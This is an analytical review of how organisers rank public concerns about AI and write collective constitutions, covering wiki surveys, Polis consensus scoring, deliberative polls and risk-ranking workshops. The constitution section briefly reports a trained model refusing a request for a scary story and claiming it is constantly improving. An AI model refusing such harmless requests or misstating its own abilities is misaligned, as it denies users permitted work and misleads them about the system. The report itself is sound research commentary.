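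The organisers relied partly on a discussion between OpenAI and six participants to work out what overreliance meant. One woman compared AI to satellite navigation, which had stopped people from memorising routes, and feared that AI would weaken independent thinking. But the six had volunteered to say more, and the organisers chose them from among the first to respond.

The organisers may well have been right that people fear overreliance on AI. Their winning statement couldn't show this, but later surveys give better evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic published a survey in which Americans rated how much each of 20 harms worried them. Job loss came first with 64%, followed by "cognitive dependency", where people can no longer think for themselves, with 56%. Dependence on AI was also the most common specific reason in Pew's open answers.

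### How the pool changes the score

As with the Borda count, a statement's score depends on which other statements are in the pool. Suppose that almost everyone prefers X, a mild statement, to an unpopular one, while a committed majority chooses Y, which expresses a worry, over nearly any other statement.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against weak rivals | 80% | 60% |
| Wins against strong rivals | 40% | 54% |
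| Score if half the rivals are strong | 60 | 57 |
| Score if three-quarters are strong | 50 | 55.5 |

X ranks higher in the first pool and Y in the second, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Organisers can therefore reverse the order of two statements by adding popular statements to the pool or removing unpopular ones, without editing either of the two.

Better formulas only partly solve this. Salganik and Levy's model corrects for which rivals a statement happened to meet, but it still averages over every statement in the pool. Elo scoring, which *Using Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Collective Intelligence* describes, gives more credit for beating a highly rated rival. But it gives each statement a single rating, so it cannot show when X does better than Y against weak rivals but worse against strong ones.

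The AI vote was only partly open by the standards of other public consultations. The organisers had written 68% of the statements in the pool, so most of a statement's rivals came from them. In Salganik and Levy's first test, a vote on how to make New York City greener, the mayor's office had written only 25 of the 269 ideas, or 9%. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 consultations on Polis, a platform where people agree or disagree with one statement at a time. In the median consultation, the organisers had written 17.6% of the statements before voting began.

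The moderators also shaped the pool by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant statements, and statements they could not act on. One example they gave of the last kind was that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". They had set these rules in advance, and excluding statements like this one makes sense for an exercise meant to produce tests of AI models, since no test can carry out a ban. But they kept the statement about letting AI run wild. The vote could therefore show that people rejected unregulated AI, but not how many would have preferred no AI.

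### Luck and the participants' statements

The project's report doesn't give the number of votes per statement or any margins of error. Respondents in the New York vote made about 22 choices each. If the 1,000 Americans did the same, each statement appeared about 320 times, and a score of 65 has a margin of error of about five points. The five leading statements, which scored between 63 and 67, would then be statistically tied.

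Two statements with almost the same meaning ranked 27 places apart. The one about AI being "used to spread misinformation" ranked 8th of 136, while the one about AI being "used for disinformation" ranked 35th. Some voters may distinguish between the two words, since disinformation is deliberate, but the gap still suggests that small differences in rank mean little.

The participants' success is harder to explain by luck. They wrote a third of the pool and all of the top five, which would have about a 1 in 330 chance of happening if authorship had nothing to do with popularity. In Salganik and Levy's tests, participants also wrote eight of the top ten ideas in New York and seven of the top ten in a vote on education for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Salganik and Levy explain that participants' ideas scored lower than the seeds on average, but there were many more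 of them and their scores varied more, so they filled most of the top places.

Participants' statements were a minority in the AI vote, so their number can't explain the result. In New York they made up 91% of the pool, so eight of the top ten was slightly less than their share. Their variety might explain the AI result, but scores based on few votes also vary more by chance. The website's formula gives a score of 67 both for seven wins and three losses and for 670 wins and 330 losses. Suppose that all 136 statements were equally popular, and that the seeds had 200 votes each but the participants' statements, which arrived late, had only 20 each. By chance alone, about six of the participants' statements would score 63 or more, and probably none of the seeds would.

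To prevent this, All Our Ideas shows pairs with few votes more often, so a pair nobody has judged is about ten times as likely to appear as one with nine votes. With this rule, most of the 44 statements probably got far more than 20 votes, but any that arrived in the last days may not have. The wins and losses of the top five would show how many votes each received. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) used the same rule in a wiki survey of 107 robotics experts, and the researchers kept recruiting until nobody added a new idea. Recruiting this way gives later ideas a fairer chance than closing the vote on a fixed date.

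Gelauff provides independent evidence that participants write popular statements. In his Polis data, 84.2% of participants' statements won majority agreement, compared with 70.1% of the organisers' opening seeds. However, organisers had rejected about 45% of participants' submissions, and those rejected after collecting votes were less popular than similar ones that stayed. Nobody filtered the seeds this way. For much of the period, Polis was also designed to show statements more often if others had agreed with them. Gelauff doesn't claim to know why the participants' statements did better.

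In the AI vote, moderators removed bad contributions and rewrote some confusing ones, so the 44 statements had also been filtered. That may explain part of their success, but it seems unlikely to explain all five places.

### What participants added

Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization*, published by the organisation that now runs All Our Ideas, argues that the public expanded the experts' agenda instead of merely approving it. This is the best argument for the method, because in a wiki survey one participant's addition can outrank every option the organisers wrote. In Schuman and Presser's job experiment, hardly anyone gave an answer that wasn't on the card, and nobody else voted on the few new answers.

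Salganik and Levy interviewed organisers and found two kinds of popular additions. Some contained new information, such as a proposal in New York to plug ships into the electricity grid so that they wouldn't run their engines in port. Others put a familiar idea in new words. For example, the top idea in New York was to keep drinking water clean by banning fracking near its sources, whereas the mayor's office would have written only about protecting the watershed.

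The leading statements on AI look more like the second kind, since regulation and misuse were familiar subjects by 2023. They still changed the project, which had set out to find risks that researchers could develop tests for. Because the most popular statements were mostly about governance and oversight, the organisers added recommendations that went beyond testing, such as monitoring AI systems after release, sharing data on how people use them and creating more forums for public input. A poll with a fixed list of testable risks could not have led to these recommendations.

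Before the vote, the organisers predicted in the Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* that their first exercises would be "imperfect and flawed".

### OpenAI's response and later votes

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* promised that the ranked list would inform tests of AI models, decisions about when to release them, and regulation. Andresen's (2023) article for OpenAI's forum, *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, also mentioned tests and release criteria.

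OpenAI's published response was less specific. The company agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation, and pointed out that it had already discussed the risk in a document on its GPT-4 model. It also said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but it didn't name any test or release criterion it would change because of the vote.

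OpenAI added that it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users. The project's description of its method mentions only the 1,000 recruits, so it is unclear whether the ChatGPT users' votes were counted in the same ranking. If they were, the ranking came from a less representative group than the report suggests.

When the project published its report in October 2023, OpenAI was already funding ten teams to experiment with public input in a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) found that most of the teams its authors spoke to were happy with the experience and their freedom. Many nevertheless had the impression that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, though this doesn't prove what the company intended. OpenAI said in its *Collective Alignment* that it had formed a team to collect outside views and use them in training its models.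 Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* summarises a later OpenAI survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, which informed changes to the company's rules for how its models should behave. Because the survey was about behaviour, it didn't produce a new ranking of risks.

A much more open vote on AI used a newer version of Polis. *Understanding Americans' Views on AI* (Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill) reports that more than 1,000 Americans cast 87,317 votes on about 150 seed statements and about 1,000 statements from participants. Moderators had removed another 300. The most important topic was privacy and surveillance, followed by regulation and accountability, deepfakes and misinformation, jobs, and education.

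Privacy and surveillance could not have come first in 2023, because the organisers had put privacy under "ethics and behaviour", which ranked eleventh, and surveillance under misuse. But because the larger pool spread votes over more statements, each statement received only about 76 on average. That gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for a statement that half of voters support. The ranking of broad topics is probably more reliable than the ranking of single statements.

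*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) also used paired voting, but participants could not add items to the vote. Each of 330 Americans saw ten random pairs from a set of 20 hopes and 20 fears, and chose which they wished society would spend money on. All 40 came from interviews with people on *Time* magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The researchers concluded that the public feared AI getting out of control, whereas advanced AI had ranked only sixth of the 15 categories in 2023. Participants also described their own fears in a separate part of the study, but nobody voted on them. Including them in the pairs would have shown whether any could beat the fears from the interviews.

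## Collective constitutions for AI models

A constitution for an AI model is a list of principles that its developer uses in training, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In a method called Constitutional AI, a language model uses these principles to choose between pairs of responses, and its choices become feedback for training. Developers usually write the principles themselves, but for a collective constitution, members of the public propose principles and vote on them.

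Many of the principles concern harms, including false information, discrimination, scams and AI systems that control people. Participants say whether they agree with each statement, whereas participants in the 2023 vote on AI risks chose between statements. The most popular principles therefore don't necessarily address the harms people most want to prevent.

### The 2023 exercise

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* what they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily by race.

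Participants had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this screening had produced more nonsense. The researchers assumed the screening wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT don't read about AI or discuss it, so the sample was probably more interested in AI than the public was.

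Participants used Polis, where they could agree or disagree with a statement, or pass. They had to cast at least 30 votes before adding statements of their own. The organisers provided 21 seed statements, seven of them adapted from the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each (34 according to the paper).

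Moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or incomprehensible, which left 275. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to do this.

### How Polis scores agreement

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the platform turns votes into opinion groups and a score for each statement.

1. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as +1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0.
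2. Most cells are empty, because few people vote on every statement. Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven.
3. A technique called principal component analysis reduces the table to two dimensions. It finds the two patterns of voting that account for most of the differences between people, and uses them as the axes of a map. People who voted alike end up close together.
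4. A clustering algorithm sorts the people on the map into groups. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates them best.
5. Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement as (1 + agree votes)/(2 + all votes). All Our Ideas adds the same numbers to its scores.
6. Polis multiplies the groups' agreement rates. The result is the statement's group-aware consensus, which ranges from 0 to 1.

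Suppose that 1,000 people form one group of 800 and another of 200, and that everyone votes on two statements about dangerous requests.

| Statement | Group of 800 | Group of 200 | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should refuse any request that might help a criminal | 90% agree | 20% agree | 76% agree | 0.18 |
| AI should warn users when a request could be dangerous | 65% agree | 60% agree | 64% agree | 0.39 |

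The first statement has more total support, with 760 people (720 + 40) compared with 640 (520 + 120). The second scores higher on group-aware consensus, because 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 is more than twice 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. Each group's rate counts equally in the product, whatever the group's size, so a group of 200 can block a statement that a group of 800 strongly supports.

### From votes to principles

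In the 2023 exercise, Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. These total 1,094, more than the number of participants, and the paper doesn't explain why. The statements scored between 0.04 and 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

To decide how many statements to use, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This put the cut-off at 0.723. Matching the two documents made training less likely to fail and the models easier to compare, but it also meant that the length of a company document determined how much support a public statement needed. A statement supported by 85% of each group would have scored 0.7225 and just missed the cut-off.

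The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. Ten statements about objectivity, for example, became four. They merged them because participants often repeated ideas without having seen earlier versions, which would have given those ideas extra weight. But the number of people who raise an idea in their own words is also a rough sign of its importance. Merging discarded that information, and the final list gives being the "least scary" the same weight as not threatening humanity.

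About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic's version included principles with no close match in the public one, such as not giving the impression of medical authority.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) describes the result as 50% divergence. Participants may never have voted on many of the company's ideas, so this figure doesn't mean the public rejected half of them. Of the seven seed statements adapted from Anthropic's constitution, five clearly reappear among the 75 principles. One of the other two is about respecting non-Western perspectives. If participants had voted on all 95 of the company's ideas, the researchers could have distinguished the ideas people rejected from those nobody had proposed.

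The researchers thought the seeds were unlikely to have made much difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) are in the final list, alone or merged with similar statements. A little under half of all the statements passed the cut-off, so the seeds don't seem to have had an advantage in the voting. They may still have influenced what participants thought to write.

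### How the models behaved

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did almost equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test.

Raters also compared how harmless the models were. The paper's text describes the scores, 22 for the company's constitution and 0 for the public one, as measures of harmlessness, but its table labels them "harmfulness". Either way, the gap means raters would prefer one model to the other only about 53% of the time.

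None of these tests measured whether a model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. A few of the responses Huang and colleagues published suggest that the principles had an effect. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the model with the public constitution refused, while the other model wrote one. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model with the public constitution replied "Absolutely!" and said it was constantly improving. That fits a principle about learning from mistakes but is hard to reconcile with another about being as truthful as possible.

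### Acceptable principles and important ones

Participants can agree with one principle without giving up another. Someone can agree that an AI should be as helpful as possible and that it should never be scary, without indicating what it should do when a user asks for a ghost story. The votes show which principles people find acceptable, but not which they consider most important.

If 95% of both groups agree that AI should not help scammers and 88% of both agree that it should never control humans, the first statement scores 0.90 and the second 0.77. At least 83% of people must agree with both statements, and all of them might consider the second far more important. A forced choice between the two could therefore reverse their order without anyone changing their mind.

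Selecting statements by consensus can even remove those that express priorities. One seed statement was that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the groups did not agree on them. Under the final constitution, the model should still encourage the common good and respect human autonomy, since people could agree on both values when they were not asked to choose between them.

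Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others, and that they left the model to resolve conflicts. Small and colleagues accept that Polis is less suited to ranking or prioritising, and recommend All Our Ideas for producing an overall order. They planned to let participants mark a statement as important to them, which would help more if each person had a limited number of marks.

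The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes one of the goals of Polis as finding "points of common ground or rough consensus". The scores don't show people's priorities, which is fine if the organisers want to know which rules most people would accept, but is a defect when someone uses the scores to decide which harm to tackle first.

### Missing votes and opinion groups

Even as a measure of acceptability, group-aware consensus depends on technical choices, such as how to handle missing votes. In 2023, the average participant voted on about 38 of the 275 statements, so about 86% of the vote table was empty. Filling the gaps with averages can make people look more alike than they are. It also pulls those who cast few votes towards the centre of the map, so Polis moves them back outwards. This adjustment would put someone who voted on 38 statements about 2.7 times as far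 from the centre as before.

Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc". It assumes that the votes people cast are a fair guide to the votes they didn't cast, but Polis doesn't choose statements purely at random. It favours new statements, those with more agreement and those that help place people on the map.

Reducing the votes to two dimensions also discards a lot of information. In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, the two dimensions captured about 28% of the variation in votes. They clearly separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, but people who agreed about Uber could still have disagreed about many other things.

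The number of groups can change which statement wins. The next table shows two statements, first with one large and one small group, then with the large group split into two that vote alike.

| Statement | Agreement in large group | Agreement in small group | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 55% | 0.495 | 0.446 |
| Y | 75% | 70% | 0.525 | 0.394 |

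With the same votes, Y wins with two groups and X wins with three, because splitting the large group makes its opinion count twice. Real groups would not vote identically on every statement, but they could still vote similarly on these two. Huang and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could check which principles would survive with three groups instead of two.

With the cut-off so close to the median, chance probably also determined whether some statements became principles. If the 2023 votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each received about 139, including about 49 from the smaller group. A statement with 85% agreement in both groups would then score 0.72, with a margin of error of about 0.11.

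Polis includes passes in the total number of votes, so passing on a statement lowers its score as much as disagreeing with it, which participants may not expect. This puts unfamiliar harms at a disadvantage. If 60% of each group agree with a statement about AI systems copying themselves and the other 40% pass because they don't understand it, the statement scores 0.36, the same as if that 40% had firmly opposed it.

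### Bland statements and minorities

The public constitution includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone would object to these, but they give a model almost no guidance. People can find more to object to in a specific statement, and its score falls sharply if one group dislikes it.

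Small and colleagues defend the formula as a way to respect dissent and protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority. In the example of the 1,000 people, it stops the 800 from imposing a rule that most of the 200 reject. The Uber consultation is also good evidence against the charge of blandness, because supporters and opponents of the company both wanted its drivers to have liability insurance, a specific policy that a government can adopt. The 2023 constitution has some specific principles too, such as one about not falling for users who pretend that the rules don't count.

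The main reason for the bland principles is more likely that people could approve as many statements as they liked than that the formula favored such statements. On the median statement in 2023, the share of people who agreed was about 75 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed. With so much agreement, ranking statements by total support would probably have selected many of the same ones.

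*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The cut-off was much stricter than a simple majority, because a statement could score 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it. But the objection holds for minorities that don't form a group of their own. If 50 of the 800 people strongly oppose a statement, they lower its score only slightly.

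Protecting groups with different opinions also doesn't necessarily protect disadvantaged people. The final constitution omits the seed statement about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities, although it includes the principle on access for people with disabilities. If a harm affects only a few people, a group that doesn't experience it can keep it off the list.

### OpenAI's comparison with its own rules

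In OpenAI's collective alignment study of August 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged examples of how a model might behave, rather than voting on general principles. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer, ranked four responses to each, and explained their choices. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

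OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

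The 80% figure measures support for the Model Spec only indirectly. OpenAI says the reasoning model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the document, so some of the agreement may come from that training. Having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec would show how much.

The figure also depends on which prompts OpenAI chose, just as a poll's results depend on which options it offers. Suppose agreement is 85% on uncontested prompts and 60% on contested ones. If a fifth of the prompts are contested, overall agreement is 80%, but if half are, it falls to 72.5%.

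Ranking responses makes people choose between them, while voting on Polis doesn't require a choice between statements. But someone may rank a cautious response first because they care about safety or simply because they prefer its tone. OpenAI acknowledges that participants didn't weigh principles against each other and might, for example, have judged erotic content without considering children's safety.

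OpenAI's researchers turned disagreements into proposals and submitted them for internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, without first asking participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. It also said it was less likely to change rules with greater authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers cannot override some rules, including those against contributing to catastrophic risks. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules on some of the gravest harms.

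### Public input in 2026

In January, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presented more data from OpenAI's participants. After ranking the responses to a prompt, people had rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. A rating further from zero meant they cared more about that criterion. This comes closer to measuring priority than an agree vote does, although a participant could still give every criterion a 10.

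The aggregation rule affects the weights too. In the full version of the data, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, its weight is 6 × 2 = 12. If one participant adds a criterion and rates it 10, nobody else sees it, so its weight is 10 × 1 = 10. Multiplying by the number of raters instead would give weights of 96 and 10. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

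When 982 people ranked new responses to some of the prompts, they preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore partly reflected people's preferences, but predicted individual choices only weakly.

In January, Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a much longer document that explains the reasons for the values the company wants its model to have. Abiri criticises it for not mentioning the 2023 exercise. He argues that publishing a constitution makes a company transparent but doesn't give it democratic authority.

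Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May, says that the company asked people from different fields and traditions for feedback while writing Claude's constitution, and has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One discussion led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and misaligned behaviour became much less common in several tests. Discussions like these can produce ideas that a vote would miss. But Anthropic chose the groups and didn't count their opinions, so the discussions provide no ranking of what the public wants.

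Frazier (2026) proposed in June that a "People's AI Constitution Council" of randomly selected citizens help shape AI models' constitutions.

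## Deliberative polls and citizens' panels

Participants in the 2023 constitution exercise voted on statements without discussing them first. A deliberative poll records people's opinions after they have heard the arguments. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to estimate what the public would think about an issue if people knew more and had talked it over. The usual steps, as Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) describe them in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, are these:

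1. Researchers interview a random sample and invite everyone in it to a weekend of discussion, usually for a payment.
2. Those who accept receive briefing papers with the main arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the issues in small groups, which the organisers put together at random. Trained moderators keep the conversation civil and make sure that it covers every argument in the briefing papers.
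4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts or policymakers who disagree with one another.
5. At the end, participants answer the same questions as at the beginning. Some polls also survey a control group of people who did not attend.

Like Converse, Fishkin and his colleagues think ordinary polls tend to record "top-of-the-head, even phantom opinions". If they are right, question wording should affect answers less after a weekend of discussion, because people who have formed a view are harder to sway.

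To test that, researchers would have to give random halves of a sample different wordings, both before and after the discussion. Suppose that before the weekend 60% chose job loss as the greatest AI risk under one wording and 40% under the other, and that afterwards the figures were 52% and 48%. Discussion would then have reduced the effect of wording from 20 points to four. Deliberative polls normally ask the same questions before and after, so they can show that opinions changed but not that they became less sensitive to wording. AI researchers' forecasts give some reason to doubt that they would, since two equivalent questions produced dates 17 years apart even among people who knew the subject well.

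### The New Haven experiment

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two experiments that separated the effects of different parts of a deliberative poll. In one, Farrar and colleagues investigated how much of the change in opinion comes from the organised discussion and how much from reading and talking at home after the invitation arrives.

In March 2002, 132 people from in and around New Haven, Connecticut, spent a weekend discussing two local issues. One was whether the regional airport should expand, keep or end its passenger flights. The other was whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses, with four options ranging from full local control to compulsory sharing. The organisers randomly assigned eight small groups (64 people) to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and tax sharing in the afternoon. The other eight groups (68 people) took the issues in the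 opposite order. Everyone discussed both issues again on Sunday.

Participants answered the questions by telephone before the weekend, then on paper after the first session and again at the end. The table shows average scores on two scales that run from −1 to 1. A positive score on one scale means people preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to local control. On the other, it means they preferred expanding the airport's passenger flights to ending them.

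| Scale | Discussed first | Before | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing | Tax sharing | −0.153 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Tax sharing | Airport | −0.074 | −0.086 | 0.232 |
| Airport expansion | Tax sharing | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.526 |
| Airport expansion | Airport | 0.500 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

People who discussed tax sharing first had moved 0.313 towards it by the middle of Saturday, while those who discussed the airport first had hardly moved. When the airport groups then discussed tax sharing, they moved 0.318 towards it. Because the topic each person discussed first was chosen at random, the organised discussion must have caused most of this change. Correct answers to factual questions about tax sharing also rose more in the groups that began with it, from 23.5% to 64.0% by the halfway point, compared with a rise from 27.3% to 33.6% in the other groups.

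The airport results were much less clear. Support for expansion fell by 0.168 among people who had just discussed the airport and by 0.085 among people who hadn't, and a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Farrar and colleagues suggest that participants had already thought about the airport, because the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on its expansion in the previous year and mentioned tax sharing only seven times. They attribute most of the airport shift to reading and conversation before the weekend. The switch from telephone to paper could also have contributed, since it affected both sets of groups at the same time.

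The final scores are more useful to someone planning a forum on several AI harms, because they show whether the order of topics had a lasting effect. Views on tax sharing ended almost level under the two orders, at 0.250 and 0.232. Overall changes on the airport scale and on a further scale about compulsory sharing also differed between the orders by no more than chance would explain. But the margins of error on these differences were roughly 0.13 to 0.21, so the experiment could have missed a moderate order effect. Sunday's joint session may also have reduced differences left over from Saturday.

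Everyone in New Haven received the same wording and the same list of options, so the experiment did not test Fishkin's implied claim about wording. It does show that discussion can change people's answers a great deal, at least on an issue they had barely thought about.

### Shared dimensions and majority cycles

Discussion might also prevent majority preferences from forming a cycle, which no change of wording can do. This hope is based on a theorem that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948.

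Suppose 100 people rank three policies for advanced AI: stop development, slow it down or continue as now. These policies form a natural line, with slowing down in the middle. Theorists call a person's ranking single-peaked if she likes options less the further they are from her favourite, in either direction. A ranking that puts stopping first, continuing second and slowing down last is not single-peaked.

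If everyone's ranking fits the same line, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and the favourite of the person in the middle beats every other option head to head. Suppose 40 people favour stopping, 25 favour slowing down and 35 favour continuing. Slowing down beats stopping by 60 to 40, because those who favour continuing prefer a slowdown to a stop. It beats continuing by 65 to 35, because those who favour stopping prefer a slowdown to continuing. A plurality count would still put slowing down last, because only 25 people rank it first.

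In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion moves people closer to this pattern. They used nine deliberative polls with 13 sets of options to rank. For each set, they found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and calculated the share that fitted it. The table gives five examples, two of them from polls for Texas electricity companies.

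| Issue | Options | Share fitting one line, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing in New Haven | 4 | 51.5% | 80.3% |
| Electricity policies (CPL) | 4 | 38.9% | 51.9% |
| Electricity goals (SWEPCO) | 5 | 23.7% | 36.2% |
| New Haven airport | 3 | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Australia's head of state | 3 | 82.8% | 77.6% |

The share rose by an average of 14 percentage points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 12 points on three that had received a moderate amount. It fell slightly on the three prominent issues. Participants who knew more at the end moved by 14.7 points on average, compared with 5.2 points for those who knew less.

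Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues think participants instead came to agree more on what their disagreement was about.

This is encouraging for a choice between stopping, slowing and continuing AI development, but less so for ranking a list of AI harms. All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the weekend discussions, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove. The case for discussion rests on simulations, in which cycles become rarer as more people's rankings fit a single dimension.

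Harms are also hard to arrange on a line. The closest comparison in these polls is the set of electricity goals, such as low cost, environmental quality and avoiding dependence on any one resource. Even after discussion, only about a third of participants who ranked five goals gave rankings that fit the same line. Fitting a line gets much harder as the list grows. Four of the six possible rankings of three options fit any given line, but only 512 of the roughly 3.6 million rankings of ten options do.

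Getting everyone to see an issue along one dimension can also have a drawback, because people may reasonably disagree about what matters. If a group learned to arrange AI harms from immediate to distant, it would avoid cycles partly by setting aside other considerations, such as who is responsible for each harm and whether victims can protect themselves.

In the same polls, the Condorcet winner changed over the weekend on eight of the 13 issues, including all three sets of electricity goals. In the CPL poll, 68% of the 146 people with a recorded first choice initially favoured new wind or solar plants, and 11% favoured conservation. Afterwards, 16% of the 206 people with a recorded first choice favoured wind or solar, and 47% favoured conservation. The later ranking may well be wiser, since participants had learned a lot about the subject. But the briefing papers, the experts and the conversation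 all helped to produce it, so they are as much a part of the elicitation method as the questions are.

### Ranking risks at Carnegie Mellon

Deliberative polls mostly ask about policies. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, among them Baruch Fischhoff, developed a method in which people rank the risks themselves. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, were responding to earlier exercises that had described risks in widely varying ways, which made them hard to compare. Details differ between studies, but a session typically runs like this:

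1. Experts define the risks and choose a set of attributes, such as expected deaths, financial cost and how well scientists understand the risk.
2. They describe every risk in a summary sheet with the same layout and the same attributes.
3. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks by overall judgment.
4. Each participant also says how important the attributes are, and the researchers use these weights to calculate a second ranking.
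5. Participants compare their two rankings, discuss the risks in a group and agree on a group ranking.
6. Each participant then gives a final ranking in private, which may differ from the group's.

In an example of the fourth step's calculation, Dana, the invented bookkeeper, receives sheets that score three AI harms from 0 to 10.

| Harm | Deaths | Money lost | Hard to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes people's jobs | 2 | 9 | 6 |
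| Fraud with cloned voices | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| AI-assisted attack on the power grid | 6 | 7 | 9 |

If she gives deaths half the weight, money 30% and difficulty of avoidance 20%, the grid attack scores (0.5 × 6) + (0.3 × 7) + (0.2 × 9) = 6.9. Job loss scores 4.9 and fraud 3.5. If she had ranked job loss first before scoring, she would have to decide whether she had misjudged the risks or misstated her weights. Unlike a poll, the method lets her see the inconsistency and gives her time to resolve it.

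Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to pupils at a fictitious middle school. The judged and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent. The average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end. Consistency and agreement were lower for the set of risks the researchers called high-variance.

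Individuals and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Dana's table suggests how this can happen. With the weight on avoidance fixed at 20%, job loss ranks above the grid attack only if money gets more than about 63% of the total weight. People with quite different values can therefore agree on the order when one risk scores badly on most attributes.

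*Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) extended the method to environmental harm. In the study, 23 laypeople ranked ten hazards in a fictional county, and the average correlation between their rankings rose from 0.39 to 0.87. Willis and colleagues suggest that the materials and discussion may have corrected misconceptions and helped people clarify their values. But conformity could produce the same increase, because people who have just agreed on a group ranking may be reluctant to depart from it.

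Comparing separate groups helps distinguish these explanations, since people can't conform to a discussion they didn't hear. In 2012, 26 volunteers in three workshops ranked ten threats to American homeland security. The three groups' final rankings had correlations of 0.78 to 0.88 with one another, so conformity within each group can't explain most of the agreement. But one group ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion first, and the others ranked it third and sixth. Participants disagreed about how likely such an attack was, and its summary sheet gave the widest range of estimates. Estimates of catastrophic AI risks also vary widely, so a single workshop would be a poor basis for ranking them.

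All three groups had read the same sheets, which may also explain part of their agreement. Giving groups different sheets would test this. EPA's *The Effect of Information Materials on Risk Rankings* describes a Carnegie Mellon project designed to do this, with each participant using one of four types of information material. For AI, a sheet that gave an expected number of deaths would probably push different harms up the ranking than one that told the story of a single victim.

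The choice of attributes can affect the ranking as much as the choice of harms. If no attribute covers emotional dependence, for instance, the calculated ranking will understate overreliance on AI. The severity scale in the Delphi study had the same weakness. Participants can still rank overreliance highly by overall judgment, so a gap between the two rankings may be a sign that an attribute is missing.

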